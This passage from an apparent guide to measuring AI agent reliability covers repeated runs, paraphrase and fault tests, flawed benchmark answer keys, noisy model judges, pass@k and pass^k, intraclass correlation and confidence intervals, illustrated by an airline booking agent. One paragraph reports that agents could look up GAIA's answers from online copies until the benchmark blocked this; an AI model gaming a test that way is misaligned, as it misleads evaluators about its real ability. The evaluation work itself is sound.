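The label helps the team decide what to fix. The harness can respond to an error message by trying again, alerting staff or passing the customer to a person. A silent failure triggers no response, and the airline may learn of it only when a customer complains. If the team later builds the cancellation rules into the tool, forbidden calls will produce error messages and leave the booking intact. The team can then judge the change against the earlier count of silent failures. It should count wrongful actions and wrongful refusals separately, because a rule inside the tool can prevent only wrongful actions.

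### Repeating a task and varying it

Repeating an identical task measures how much the agent's behaviour varies between runs. To test whether the agent copes with new wording, altered data or a broken tool, the team has to introduce those changes one kind at a time. Rabanser and colleagues did both in their study of 15 models.

| Test | What they did | Example for the airline |
|---|---|---|
| Identical repeats | Ran each task five times | The accidental-booking request, unchanged |
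| Paraphrase | Had GPT-4o write five rewordings of each task | "I didn't mean to buy this" |
| Data format | Changed names and formats in the tools' interfaces | `cabin` becomes `cabin_class`, and dates change from 2026-12-05 to 5 Dec 2026 |
| Tool fault | Injected connection, login and tool-call errors with a probability of 0.2 | The booking lookup times out |

They scored each kind of change against the unchanged tasks:

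R = min(success rate with the change / success rate without it, 1)

In an invented example, an agent that succeeds in 80% of ordinary runs and 68% of paraphrased ones has a ratio R of 0.68 / 0.80 = 0.85. If a new data format makes the agent fail five tasks it used to pass and pass five it used to fail, R is still 1, so the team should also keep the results for each task.

Most models scored close to the maximum with tool faults and changed formats, but they differed widely in how well they handled paraphrases. Rabanser and colleagues note that they tested only some of the changes a deployed agent could face. Still, a team with a limited budget should probably spend more of it on testing paraphrases than tool faults.

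A paraphrase must not change the right answer. "I booked by accident" and "I'm too ill to travel" are both requests to cancel, but insurance may cover only the second. Someone who knows the policy should check the rewordings, particularly if a model wrote them. Each wording also needs several runs, because a single failure may be caused by the wording or by chance.

For format tests, the team changes how the tools present the data but not the facts. For fault tests, it should save the list of faults so that it can test two versions of the agent with the same ones. A fault probability of 0.2 is quite severe if it applies to each call independently, because a run with five calls then has a 67% chance of at least one fault (1 − 0.8⁵).

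The test suite should include a separate task in which the tool cancels a booking but the connection drops before the confirmation reaches the agent. The agent may then tell the customer that the cancellation failed, or call the tool again.

### When the answer key is wrong

Errors in the test itself cause some failures. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because an audit by Cuadron and colleagues found errors in the other 24. Princeton University's *Benchmark*, a page that describes the reduced set, lists wrong passenger details, answer keys that contradict the policy, ambiguous requests, and past dates that make the requested action impossible.

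One answer key required the agent to cancel a booking without first confirming that the customer was eligible, so an agent that followed the policy would fail. Another required a $150 certificate for a delayed flight, although the policy allows one only after the customer changes or cancels the booking, and this customer wanted to do neither. Cuadron and colleagues estimate that such faults limited airline scores to about 70%. They corrected the tasks and tested three models on both versions, averaging three runs.

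| Model | Original airline tasks | Corrected airline tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% |

GPT-5 went from last place to first. The gains came partly from better answer keys and partly from clearer customer instructions, because the researchers also added missing details to 31 instructions that had been too vague. For example, a customer might ask to pay with "the credit card" when there were two on file and only one counted as correct.

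A wrong answer key affects some measurements more than others. An agent that solves a task and reports high confidence looks overconfident if the key marks it wrong. Rabanser and colleagues compared the full and reduced sets and found that confidence matched results much more closely on the reduced set, but consistency did not reliably improve. This makes sense because a wrong key can fail the same correct behaviour every time, which makes the agent look perfectly consistent.

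The maintainers of *τ²-Bench* have since corrected tasks in all three of its original areas, often in response to outside audits. According to Sierra, leading models now routinely succeed on more than 80% of the tasks, so scores from 2024 and 2025 are weak evidence of how current agents perform.

### Judges that disagree with themselves

A language model that grades replies varies for the same reasons as the agent. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, tested nine leading models on questions such as whether a reply was safe, using cases where judges were likely to be unsure. The researchers repeated the question, added a meaningless string of characters or swapped the order of two arguments. On average, each model changed between 2% and 9% of its verdicts.

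Judges that compare two replies can be much less stable. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small, older OpenAI models to choose the better of two good replies, 50 times for each of 29 questions. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the majority. Many questions produced almost no disagreement, but on one the figure was 56%. The order of the replies also changed between attempts, which may account for some of the disagreement. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most reliable judge on a similar task gave the same verdict on all three attempts in only 61.3% of cases.

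Noise in the judge's grading can make a steady agent look erratic. To measure this noise, the team can have the judge grade the same saved transcripts several times. Any change in the verdict must then come from the judge, because the agent did not run again.

A majority vote reduces the noise. Yagubyan found that it took 11 votes on average to match the majority of 50 with 95% probability. But voting doesn't help if the judge tends to make the same mistake. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, found that each judge was consistently too harsh or too lenient, and concluded that "replication sharpens a biased estimate". Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges, two of which repeated their verdicts almost perfectly but strongly favoured a reply because of its position.

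To find such errors, people have to label some of the replies the judge has graded. The team then needs separate agreement rates for good and bad replies, because overall agreement can be high even when the judge misses every bad reply. If 90% of the agent's explanations are accurate, a judge that approves everything agrees with people 90% of the time.

### Correcting a score for judge error

With those two rates, the team can correct the score. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula that epidemiologists developed for imperfect medical tests:

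θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Here p is the share of replies that the judge approves, and θ is the estimated share that people would approve. The judge's *sensitivity*, q₁, is the share of good replies that it approves, and its *specificity*, q₀, is the share of bad replies that it rejects.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the airline wants to know how often its agent explains a refusal accurately. A judge reads 1,000 explanations and approves 690, so p = 0.69. Staff separately label 100 accurate explanations, of which the judge approves 95, and 100 inaccurate ones, of which it rejects 70. Then:

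θ = (0.69 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.39 / 0.65 = 0.60

The agent explains its refusals accurately about 60% of the time, although the judge approves 69% of its explanations. Of every 1,000 explanations, the judge would correctly approve 570 of the 600 accurate ones and mistakenly approve 120 of the 400 inaccurate ones, for a total of 690.

The correction adds uncertainty, because 200 labels give only rough values for q₀ and q₁. Lee and colleagues' 95% confidence interval, which accounts for this, runs from 52% to 68% in the example. An ordinary interval around the raw score is narrower, from 66% to 72%, but excludes 60%. Both intervals treat the 1,000 explanations as independent, which repeated runs of the same task are not. Most of the uncertainty comes from the human labels. Even if the judge read an unlimited number of explanations, the corrected estimate would still have a margin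 of error of about seven percentage points, so extra labels would help the airline more than extra explanations.

The formula works poorly with a weak judge because dividing by its denominator, q₀ + q₁ − 1, magnifies any error in the other numbers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) focuses on this denominator, known as Youden's J. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that approves good and bad replies equally often. Dividing by J multiplies errors by about 1.5 in the airline example, and by ten if J is 0.1.

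Comparing two versions of an agent can also mislead if the judge is better at spotting one version's mistakes. Suppose the airline's new version gives accurate explanations only 55% of the time but writes its wrong ones more convincingly, so the judge rejects 50% of them instead of 70%. The judge then approves about 75% of all explanations. If the team corrects this score with the old values of q₀ and q₁, it gets 69%, so accuracy appears to have risen by nine points when it actually fell by five.

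Fiedler found a real case of this reversal in a comparison of two models on biology questions. One judge had a J of 0.09 for the first model's answers and 0.38 for the second's, and using the same correction for both could produce a confident result in the wrong direction. The airline should therefore label a sample of replies from each version, and mix them so that the staff don't know which version wrote each reply.

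## Summarising repeated runs

Once the grader has marked every run, the team has a grid of passes and failures, with a row for each task and a column for each run. A single average hides how the failures are spread across the grid, including whether the same few tasks fail every time.

### Success rate, pass@k and pass^k

The *success rate*, often written as pass@1, is the share of runs that succeed, averaged over tasks. When the agent attempts the same task k times, *pass@k* is the probability that at least one run succeeds, and *pass^k* is the probability that all k succeed.

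If the agent succeeds on a task with probability p and the runs are independent, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k is pᵏ. In practice the team doesn't know p. It has c successes in m runs, from which it can estimate both measures for any k up to m:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(m, k)

C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of m, and C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from the c successes, which is zero if c is less than k. The second formula gives the share of groups of k runs that contain only successes, and the first gives the share that contain at least one success. The team calculates each figure for each task, then averages over the tasks. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, trace the pass@k estimator to a 2021 paper by Mark Chen and colleagues on models that write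 code, and pass^k to τ-bench.

Two invented agents, each tested on the same ten tasks, show what the measures add.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Always succeeds on 8 tasks, never on the other 2 | Succeeds 80% of the time on every task |
| Success rate | 80% | 80% |
| pass@5 | 80% | 99.97% |
| pass^5 | 80% | 33% |

Repeating a task doesn't change agent A's result. Agent B will almost certainly succeed at least once in five attempts, but it succeeds in all five only about a third of the time (0.8⁵). The table also shows why the averaging has to come last. Averaging agent A's results to 80% first and then taking the fifth power would give 33% instead of the correct 80%.

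Real agents fall between the two. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) quotes a τ-bench result in which GPT-4o had a success rate of 61% and a pass^8 of 25% on retail tasks. If every task had been equally hard for it, pass^8 would have been about 2% (0.61⁸). GPT-4o must have succeeded nearly every time on some tasks and much less often on others.

The team can sort the tasks by whether the agent solved them in every run, some runs or no runs, as *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) does. Agent A's two hopeless tasks would fall into the last group.

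### Why 8 successes in 10 runs give 22%

Suppose the team runs agent B ten times on one task and it succeeds eight times. The obvious estimate of pass^5 is 0.8⁵, or 33%. The formula gives a lower figure:

C(8, 5) / C(10, 5) = 56 / 252 = 22%

The two calculations differ in whether the same run can count more than once. The formula uses five different runs, so each success chosen leaves one fewer for the next choice: 8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8 × 5/7 × 4/6 = 22%. Taking the fifth power amounts to putting each run back before choosing again, so a single lucky success can count several times.

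Agent B's true rate happens to be 80%, so 33% is correct and 22% is too low. But the team can't know the true rate, and another ten runs could easily produce seven or nine successes. The next table lists what each calculation gives for every likely number of successes.

| Successes in 10 runs | How often agent B gets this result | Estimate from the formula | Estimate from (c/m)⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
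| 10 | 10.7% | 100% | 100% |
| 9 | 26.8% | 50% | 59% |
| 8 | 30.2% | 22% | 33% |
| 7 | 20.1% | 8% | 17% |
| 6 | 8.8% | 2% | 8% |
| 5 or fewer | 3.3% | Under 1% | 3% or less |
| Average, weighted by frequency | | 33% | 41% |

The formula is right on average, while the simple power averages eight points too high. Milletarì and Kundu explain that raising a number to a power exaggerates lucky results more than unlucky ones. Any single estimate from ten runs is still imprecise, as the spread in the third column shows. Averaging over many tasks largely cancels these random errors, but it doesn't remove an upward bias present in every task.

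*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which introduces the business-task benchmark Thinkingbox, runs each task 20 times and reports (c/m)ᵏ instead of the unbiased estimate, because the unbiased formula gives zero whenever a task has fewer than k successes. But without those zeros, the high estimates from other sets of runs would bias the average upward. With k = 20, a task with 19 successes scores zero on the unbiased formula and 36% on the simple power, even though the agent failed one of the 20 runs.

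Choosing k close to m also causes problems. *AgentWorld* (2026), on testing information-retrieval agents, correctly calculates an estimated pass^8 of 2.2% from 8 successes in 10 runs, but interprets it as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. An agent with a true success rate of 80% would succeed eight times in a row about 17% of the time. The estimate is low because only one of the 45 possible groups of eight runs consists entirely of successes. Eight users will also usually bring different requests. If each brings one of the ten tasks at random, agents A and B each have a 17% chance of satisfying all eight.

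Both c and m must count complete runs. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) shows that counting the checks inside a single run instead can inflate the score. A coding agent that makes one attempt and passes 4 of 10 automated tests would get a pass@5 of 98%, although it has not produced a working program.

The runs must also be independent. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), the estimators are valid when earlier attempts leave the external state unchanged for later ones, which is another reason to restore the booking database between runs. Even then, runs can share a hidden condition. Suppose a provider switches daily between two versions of a model, one that always succeeds on a task and one that succeeds 60% of the time. The average success rate is 80%, so five independent runs would all succeed with a probability of 33%, but five runs on the same day all succeed with a probability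 of 54%. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proposes looking for a shared cause when the observed figures are far from those that independent runs would give.

### Choosing between them

The success rate is the right measure for planning a workload. If 1,000 customers bring a typical mix of requests, either invented agent will fail about 200 of them, so the airline needs enough staff to help those customers.

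Pass@k suits tasks where a reliable check can pick out a good attempt and discard the rest. A programmer can ask for five versions of a fix and keep one that passes the tests. An airline can't do this with live bookings, because a correct second attempt doesn't undo a wrongful cancellation in the first. For an agent that handles live bookings, pass@k is mainly useful to developers, since a high pass@k with a low pass^k shows that the agent can do the task but not consistently, as Bjarnason and colleagues also point out.

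Pass^k is the better measure when the same kind of request keeps arriving and customers expect the same treatment. It is stricter than the success rate, and the gap grows with k, so a published pass^k is hard to interpret unless k is also reported.

The team can also apply the pass@k formula to forbidden cancellations instead of successes. A customer who gets a refusal can start a new conversation and ask again. If the agent proposes the cancellation in 8% of conversations, as in the earlier invented example, there is a 34% chance that it will do so at least once in five independent attempts. A permissive tool would then carry out the cancellation.

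Milletarì and Kundu show how the measures work together on Qwen-3.8-27b before and after extra training, using Thinkingbox. Training raised the success rate in all five business areas, for example from 47.9% to 62.4% in banking support and from 64.0% to 67.9% in retail. The difference between the two versions was no longer statistically significant at pass@5 and had almost vanished at pass@20, while pass^k improved. The training mostly made the model more consistent on tasks it could already solve, without enabling it to solve many new ones. Even in banking support, where the average rose most, the observed success rate fell on 28 of the 104 tasks.

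### Intraclass correlation

*Intraclass correlation* (ICC) compresses the difference between agents A and B into one number. Medical researchers and psychologists have long used it to check whether a measurement gives stable results. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, a study from the search company You.com, applied it to agents:

ICC = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²)

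Here σ_b² is the variance of the success rates across tasks, and σ_w² is the variance between runs of the same task, averaged over tasks. For a task with success rate p, the variance between runs is p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5. Agent A's results differ only between tasks (σ_b² = 0.16, σ_w² = 0), so its ICC is 1. Agent B's differ only between runs (σ_b² = 0, σ_w² = 0.16), so its ICC is 0.

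The researchers tested agents on questions from two benchmarks, GAIA and FRAMES, running each question 64 times in the main experiments. GAIA's questions have three levels of difficulty and require an agent to browse the web, read files and calculate. The researchers used the 165 questions in its validation set. Princeton University considers GAIA well suited to repeated runs because each question has a single answer that a program can check. FRAMES questions require an agent to combine facts from several documents, and the researchers used a random sample of 50. These are the results for two models with web search.

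| Questions | GPT-4o accuracy | GPT-4o ICC | GPT-5 accuracy | GPT-5 ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA level 1 | 22.7% | 0.561 | 62.3% | 0.774 |
| GAIA level 2 | 23.2% | 0.662 | 54.2% | 0.745 |
| GAIA level 3 | 6.6% | 0.304 | 44.2% | 0.629 |
| FRAMES | 63.5% | 0.735 | 77.3% | 0.496 |

GPT-5 was more accurate throughout, but its ICC on FRAMES was much lower. The published figures imply that its variance between runs there was about 0.09, against 0.06 for GPT-4o, so the lower ICC does reflect less consistent behaviour. A team that replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 for its accuracy would also have got a less predictable agent on such tasks.

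The GAIA results are harder to interpret. At level 3, GPT-5's variance between runs of the same question was about 0.09, against 0.04 for GPT-4o, although Mustahsan and colleagues treat the doubling of the ICC as a sign that GPT-5 was more consistent. GPT-4o failed almost every question almost every time, which left little variation of any kind. GPT-5's ICC was higher because it did much better on some questions than on others. The ICC therefore depends on the choice of tasks as well as on the agent. If an agent succeeded in 98% of runs on every task in a suite of equally easy cancellation requests, its ICC would be zero, and the researchers class anything below 0.5 as "poor" reliability.

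For this reason the team should report the variance between runs alongside the ICC, as Mustahsan and colleagues recommend. It also needs enough runs for the ICC estimate to settle, which took 8 to 16 runs per question on GAIA's two easier levels and about 32 on the hardest. With only two runs, GPT-4o's ICC at level 3 came out at 0.428 instead of 0.304. Two equally hard questions can easily get different averages from two runs each, and the calculation counts this chance difference as a difference in difficulty.

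### Princeton's measures of consistency

Rabanser and colleagues examined what the agent did on the way to its result, which none of the measures above covers. Besides the tests with paraphrases, changed formats and faulty tools, they ran each unchanged task five times, using the 26 sound airline tasks from τ-bench and the same 165 GAIA questions. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, and measured consistency in four ways.

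| What they compared | Calculation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the share of the five runs that succeeded | 5 or 0 successes score 1, 4 or 1 score 0.36, and 3 or 2 score 0.04 |
| Path, by mix of actions | One minus the average difference between two runs in how often they used each kind of action (the Jensen–Shannon divergence) | Two runs with the same calls in a different order score 1 |
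| Path, by order of actions | One minus the average number of edits that turn one run's list of actions into another's, divided by the length of the longer list | Swapping the first two of three calls takes two edits and scores 0.33 |
| Resources | exp(−CV), where CV is the standard deviation divided by the mean, averaged over cost, time and similar quantities | One run of 1,000 tokens and one of 50,000 score about 0.38 |

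A low outcome score can mean unfair treatment. In the researchers' example, an airline agent approves the same refund request in three of five attempts and denies it in the other two, giving it an outcome score of 0.04.

Path consistency matters most where someone has to audit the work or where the rules require steps in a set order. For the airline, two runs can cancel the same eligible booking, and so have the same outcome, even though only one asked the customer first. A path score shows that the runs differ, but not which one broke the rule.

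Resource scores help with budgets. An agent whose cost swings widely on identical requests is hard to plan for, even if it always succeeds.

Rabanser and colleagues found that outcome consistency was modest for every model and that current leading models did not reliably improve it on both benchmarks. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. The researchers suggest that a larger model can solve a task in more ways and so varies more between them. They also found that agents took similar kinds of action from run to run but in a different order, a pattern they call "what but not when". Some of the difference between these two results comes from how they are measured, because two runs that use different tools must also have different sequences, while two runs that use the same tools may have the same sequence or different ones.

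The researchers ran these tests at temperature zero wherever the model allowed it. They acknowledge that consistency may be lower in practice if an agent needs a higher temperature to reach its best accuracy. They also used only one harness per benchmark, and another harness could produce different results.

### Whether reliability really lagged behind accuracy

The study's headline result is that accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of model releases while reliability improved only slightly. The overall reliability score is the average of three parts:

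- consistency, from the four measures above
- robustness, from the tests with paraphrases, changed formats and faults
- predictability, which compares the agent's stated confidence after each task with the actual result

The researchers keep safety violations out of the average, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster in the remaining 1% would still score well. Reliability rose moderately on τ-bench but barely changed on GAIA, where agents work on the open web.

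Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes the results online. As of late November 2026, its newest models were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, so it did not yet cover GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. All four were clearly more accurate than earlier models, but on GAIA neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 4.7 was more reliable than its predecessor. Scores also depend heavily on the tasks, and Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 shows a consistency of 0.61 on one benchmark and 0.84 on the other.

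Across the 15 models on the dashboard, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, but overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Much of this difference comes from how reliability is scored. Robustness makes up a third of the overall score and had little room to rise, since every model scored between 0.84 and 0.99. An agent that fails every time also scores high on outcome consistency. The least accurate model has the fifth-highest outcome consistency, at 0.80. The nearly flat reliability trend is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. The outcome consistency scores of the most accurate models are better evidence. None of the 15 models scores above 0.87, so even the best succeed in some runs and fail in others on the same task.

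The true figures are probably lower, because (2p − 1)² is biased upward when there are few runs. A task that the agent solves exactly half the time should score zero, but it can't in five runs because five is odd. It scores 0.04 in 20 cases out of 32, 0.36 in 10 and 1 in the remaining 2, for an average of 0.2. The bias is 4p(1 − p)/m, where p is the true success rate and m the number of runs, so 20 runs would reduce it to 0.05 for this task. Comparisons between the 15 models are still reasonable because all had five runs per task, but a team's score from 20 runs is not comparable with Princeton's from five.

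The researchers deliberately chose this formula to describe the runs they had observed, not to estimate a long-run rate. It replaced an earlier formula that wrongly gave a task zero whenever its five runs did not all agree, an error that four outside readers reported. The same update blocked several ways agents could look up GAIA's answers, including online copies of the answer file, so the current figures are more trustworthy than those in early versions of the paper.

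### When consistency matters less

Consistency may not be desirable in open-ended work. A brainstorming tool works poorly if it returns the same ideas every time, and an agent that tries several routes may find a better solution or handle obstacles better. Training an agent to be consistent could also discourage it from exploring, which is how it learns new methods.

Rabanser and colleagues accept all of this, but reply that each measure describes behaviour, and that whether a high score is good depends on the job. Users can weight the measures differently or leave some out, and they suggest dropping path consistency where flexibility is valuable. They also argue that unattended agents need to be more reliable than assistants whose work a person checks. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but is unacceptable if it acts alone.

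The reply is convincing for the individual measures, and the objection is mostly about the path. A brainstorming tool can offer different ideas in every run and still produce a usable list each time, which would give it a perfect outcome score. But if the right weights depend on the job, one overall reliability score can't rank agents for every job. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) avoids this problem by keeping the measures separate and setting a minimum for each before the runs begin. That also suits the airline, which has good reason to insist on consistent refunds but little to care whether the agent looks up the customer or the booking first.

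### Reliability over long tasks

Longer tasks give an agent more chances to go wrong. If each step succeeds with probability s, independently of the others, and the agent can't recover from a mistake, it completes n steps with probability sⁿ. At 99% per step, it completes about 90% of ten-step tasks and 37% of 100-step tasks.

The real decline can be steeper because steps are not independent. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that in long runs, average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last third, and agents rarely recovered after a first error.

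Khanal and colleagues measured the effect on whole tasks. They wrote 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, and sorted them by how long a person would need. Ten open-weight models attempted each task three times in each of two harnesses. These are the average success rates in the simpler harness.

| Time a person would need | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% |
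| 5 to 30 minutes | 59.8% |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 50.5% |
| 2 hours or more | 52.1% |

The kind of work mattered as much as its length. On a score that gives partial credit, software engineering fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, while document processing fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. In a pilot study, document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes needed four to eight tool calls, while software tasks of similar length needed 15 to 25. The number of steps the agent must take is therefore probably a better guide to its performance than the time a person would need.

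Khanal and colleagues also conclude that success falls faster as tasks get longer than it would if errors were independent. For one model, Qwen3 30B, they raise its 75.8% success rate on short tasks to the fourth power to predict 33% on long ones, and observe 22%. This assumes that a long task has four times as many steps as a short one. If it had six times as many, the prediction would be 19%, slightly below the observed rate. The exact shape of the decline is therefore not well supported, though the overall decline is.

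The best four models varied more from task to task on long work than on short work, because they solved some long tasks and not others. The weakest two failed nearly all the long tasks, so their results varied little. As with the outcome score, a model that fails steadily can look consistent.

Some airline requests need only a single lookup and a refusal, while others involve rebooking a family on a multi-city trip. The team should record how many tool calls each task's reference solution needs and report results for short and long tasks separately, because the overall score on a suite of mostly short tasks will overstate how well the agent handles long ones.

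## How many runs are needed, and how to compare two versions

The number of runs needed depends on the decision they support. Suppose the airline has a suite of 50 tasks. If its managers have listed these as cases that must work, the team needs the agent's success rate on exactly those tasks. Before a launch, the team needs to know how the agent will handle customers whose requests aren't in the suite. When someone rewrites the agent's instructions, the team needs to know whether the new version is better. The team can use the same grid of passes and failures for all three decisions, but the margin of error differs.

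### Fixed tasks and new tasks

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes two success rates. *Benchmark accuracy* is performance on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark, and *generalised accuracy* is performance on all the potential questions like them. The two estimates may be almost the same, but the estimate of generalised accuracy is more uncertain, because another sample of questions might have been easier or harder. Two models may therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy, according to NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*.

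A launch decision depends on generalised accuracy, which is the agent's accuracy on questions like those in the suite. If the airline's developers wrote all 50 tasks from past failures, the suite measures how the agent handles requests that resemble past failures, which are probably harder than average. No formula corrects for this, so a team that wants a figure for ordinary customers has to draw some of its tasks at random from real requests.

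### What repeated runs can reduce

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025), a study from Meta, describes two reasons a score varies. *Data noise* comes from which tasks were sampled for the suite, and *prediction noise* comes from the model acting differently each time it runs the same task.

The result of one run is s = x + e, where x is the agent's true success rate on the task and e is the amount by which this run differs from it. If x is 0.8, then e is +0.2 when the run succeeds (s = 1) and −0.8 when it fails (s = 0). On any given task, e averages zero, so it is uncorrelated with x, and the variance of s is the sum of their variances. The variance of x across tasks is σ_b², and the variance of e, averaged over tasks, is σ_w². These are the same two quantities as in the intraclass correlation.

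Averaging K independent runs of a task divides the variance of e by K but leaves x alone, because every run of the task has the same x. Averaging over n independent tasks then divides everything by n:

Variance of the score = (σ_b² + σ_w² / K) / n

The square root of this variance is the *standard error*, roughly the typical distance between the measured score and the true score. Adding tasks reduces both kinds of noise, while adding runs per task reduces only prediction noise.

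*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a statistical guide by a researcher at Anthropic, gives an example in which the tasks' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. This makes σ_b² 1/12 and σ_w² 1/6. The last column applies the result to a suite of 100 tasks.

| Runs per task | Data noise | Prediction noise | Total | Reduction | Standard error, 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
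| 1 | 1/12 | 1/6 | 1/4 | | 5.0 points |
| 2 | 1/12 | 1/12 | 1/6 | One third | 4.1 points |
| 4 | 1/12 | 1/24 | 1/8 | One half | 3.5 points |
| 6 | 1/12 | 1/36 | 1/9 | Five ninths | 3.3 points |
| Unlimited | 1/12 | 0 | 1/12 | Two thirds | 2.9 points |

Running each task a second time cuts the variance by a third, more than any later run does. Doubling the number of tasks instead would take the same number of runs and halve the variance, but someone has to write and check the new tasks.

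Repetition can help much less on real suites than in Miller's example, where unlimited runs would make the confidence interval 42% narrower than a single run would. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) had 16 models attempt 99 recent programming problems, five times each with each of two prompts. Unlimited runs would narrow the interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the model that varied most. The models passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems, so there was little variation for repetition to average out. The researchers used a temperature of 0.3 and asked for a single program each time, so an agent that makes many tool calls at a higher temperature could vary more.

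Zhou and colleagues also give a formula for the best number of runs per task under a fixed budget:

K = √( (σ_w² / σ_b²) × (cost of a new task / cost of a run) )

Suppose writing and checking an airline task costs as much as 100 runs. With the measured variance ratio of 0.28, the team should run each task about five times. With Miller's ratio of 2, it should run each about 14 times. The exact number matters little, since using five runs instead of the optimal 16 widened the interval by only 1.3% in the researchers' example.

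The team can't know its own ratio from one run per task. Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot with two or three runs of each task, from which it can calculate:

σ_w² ≈ the average over tasks of p(1 − p) × K / (K − 1)

σ_b² ≈ the variance of p across tasks, minus σ_w² / K

Here p is the share of a task's K runs that succeeded. The subtraction removes the part of the variance between task averages that is due to chance.

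A developer can also use the two variances to tell what kind of problem an agent has. NIST describes a group of models that averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on questions about whether an argument is logically valid. On the table problems, the models were more consistent on each question, but their scores varied more between questions. A developer could improve the table score by finding and working on the hard questions, but this approach is less promising for the logic questions.

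### Why 1,000 runs are not 1,000 independent results

When a team runs 50 tasks 20 times each, the 20 runs of a task share its difficulty, so their results are not independent. *Pooling* all 1,000 results in the usual formula for the standard error of a percentage, √(p(1 − p) / 1,000), assumes that they are.

Pooling can give a badly wrong standard error, as it does for Agent A from the earlier example, which always succeeds on eight tasks and always fails on the other two. If the team runs each of the ten tasks ten times, pooling gives a standard error of 4 points. It should be zero for benchmark accuracy, because the agent will score 80% every time it runs these ten tasks. The correct figure for generalised accuracy is about 13 points, because the team has seen only ten tasks.

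Zhou and colleagues found that the pooled interval in their data was about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the fixed set. With correct intervals, they could not tell the two models apart in 12 of the 15 adjacent pairs in their 16-model ranking.

The remedy is to average each task's runs and treat those averages as the data. For new tasks, the standard error is the standard deviation of the task averages divided by √n. For the fixed tasks, it is √(σ_w² / (nK)).

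The *design effect* measures how much pooling understates the variance for new tasks. It equals 1 + (K − 1) × ICC, where K is the number of runs per task and ICC is the intraclass correlation. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of AI code editing with 36 tasks, originally calculated how many runs it needed as if all runs were independent. It eventually ran each task 13 times, and the design effect was between 2.4 and 12.4, depending on the model and the outcome. At 12.4, 13 runs of a task carry about as much information as one. The study therefore used tasks, not runs, as the unit in its statistical tests and acknowledged that the original calculation no longer applied.

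Whole tasks can also be related. For example, an agent that misunderstands the cancellation rule may fail all 25 wordings of the accidental-booking request. Miller recommends treating such a group as a *cluster* and calculating how far the scores in it move together:

SE = √( SE₀² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) )

SE₀ is the ordinary standard error, s̄ is the average score, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different tasks i and j in the same cluster. If scores on the tasks in a cluster rise and fall together, the sum is positive and the standard error grows. The size of the adjustment varies between benchmarks, so the airline won't know how much it matters for its own tasks until it checks. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the ordinary one. On another reading test, the correct standard error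 was only 10% larger. In *OpenGameEval* (2026), a benchmark for agents that program in a game engine, tasks set in the same place were essentially uncorrelated, so the adjustment was negligible.

### Intervals for small suites

If the agent succeeds in 8 of 10 independent runs of one task, the textbook 95% interval is 80% plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or 55% to 105%. If all ten runs succeed, the same method gives 100% to 100%, even though ten runs can't prove that the agent never fails.

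The *Wilson interval* avoids both absurdities. With c successes in m runs, p = c/m and z = 1.96, it is:

( p + z²/2m ± z √( p(1 − p)/m + z²/4m² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/m )

If an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 runs, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is about 49% to 94%. If it succeeds in all 10, the interval is about 72% to 100%. Both intervals include 75% and 90%, so ten runs can't reliably distinguish between agents with those success rates. Rare but serious failures need far more runs, and an upper bound on their rate matters more than an estimate.

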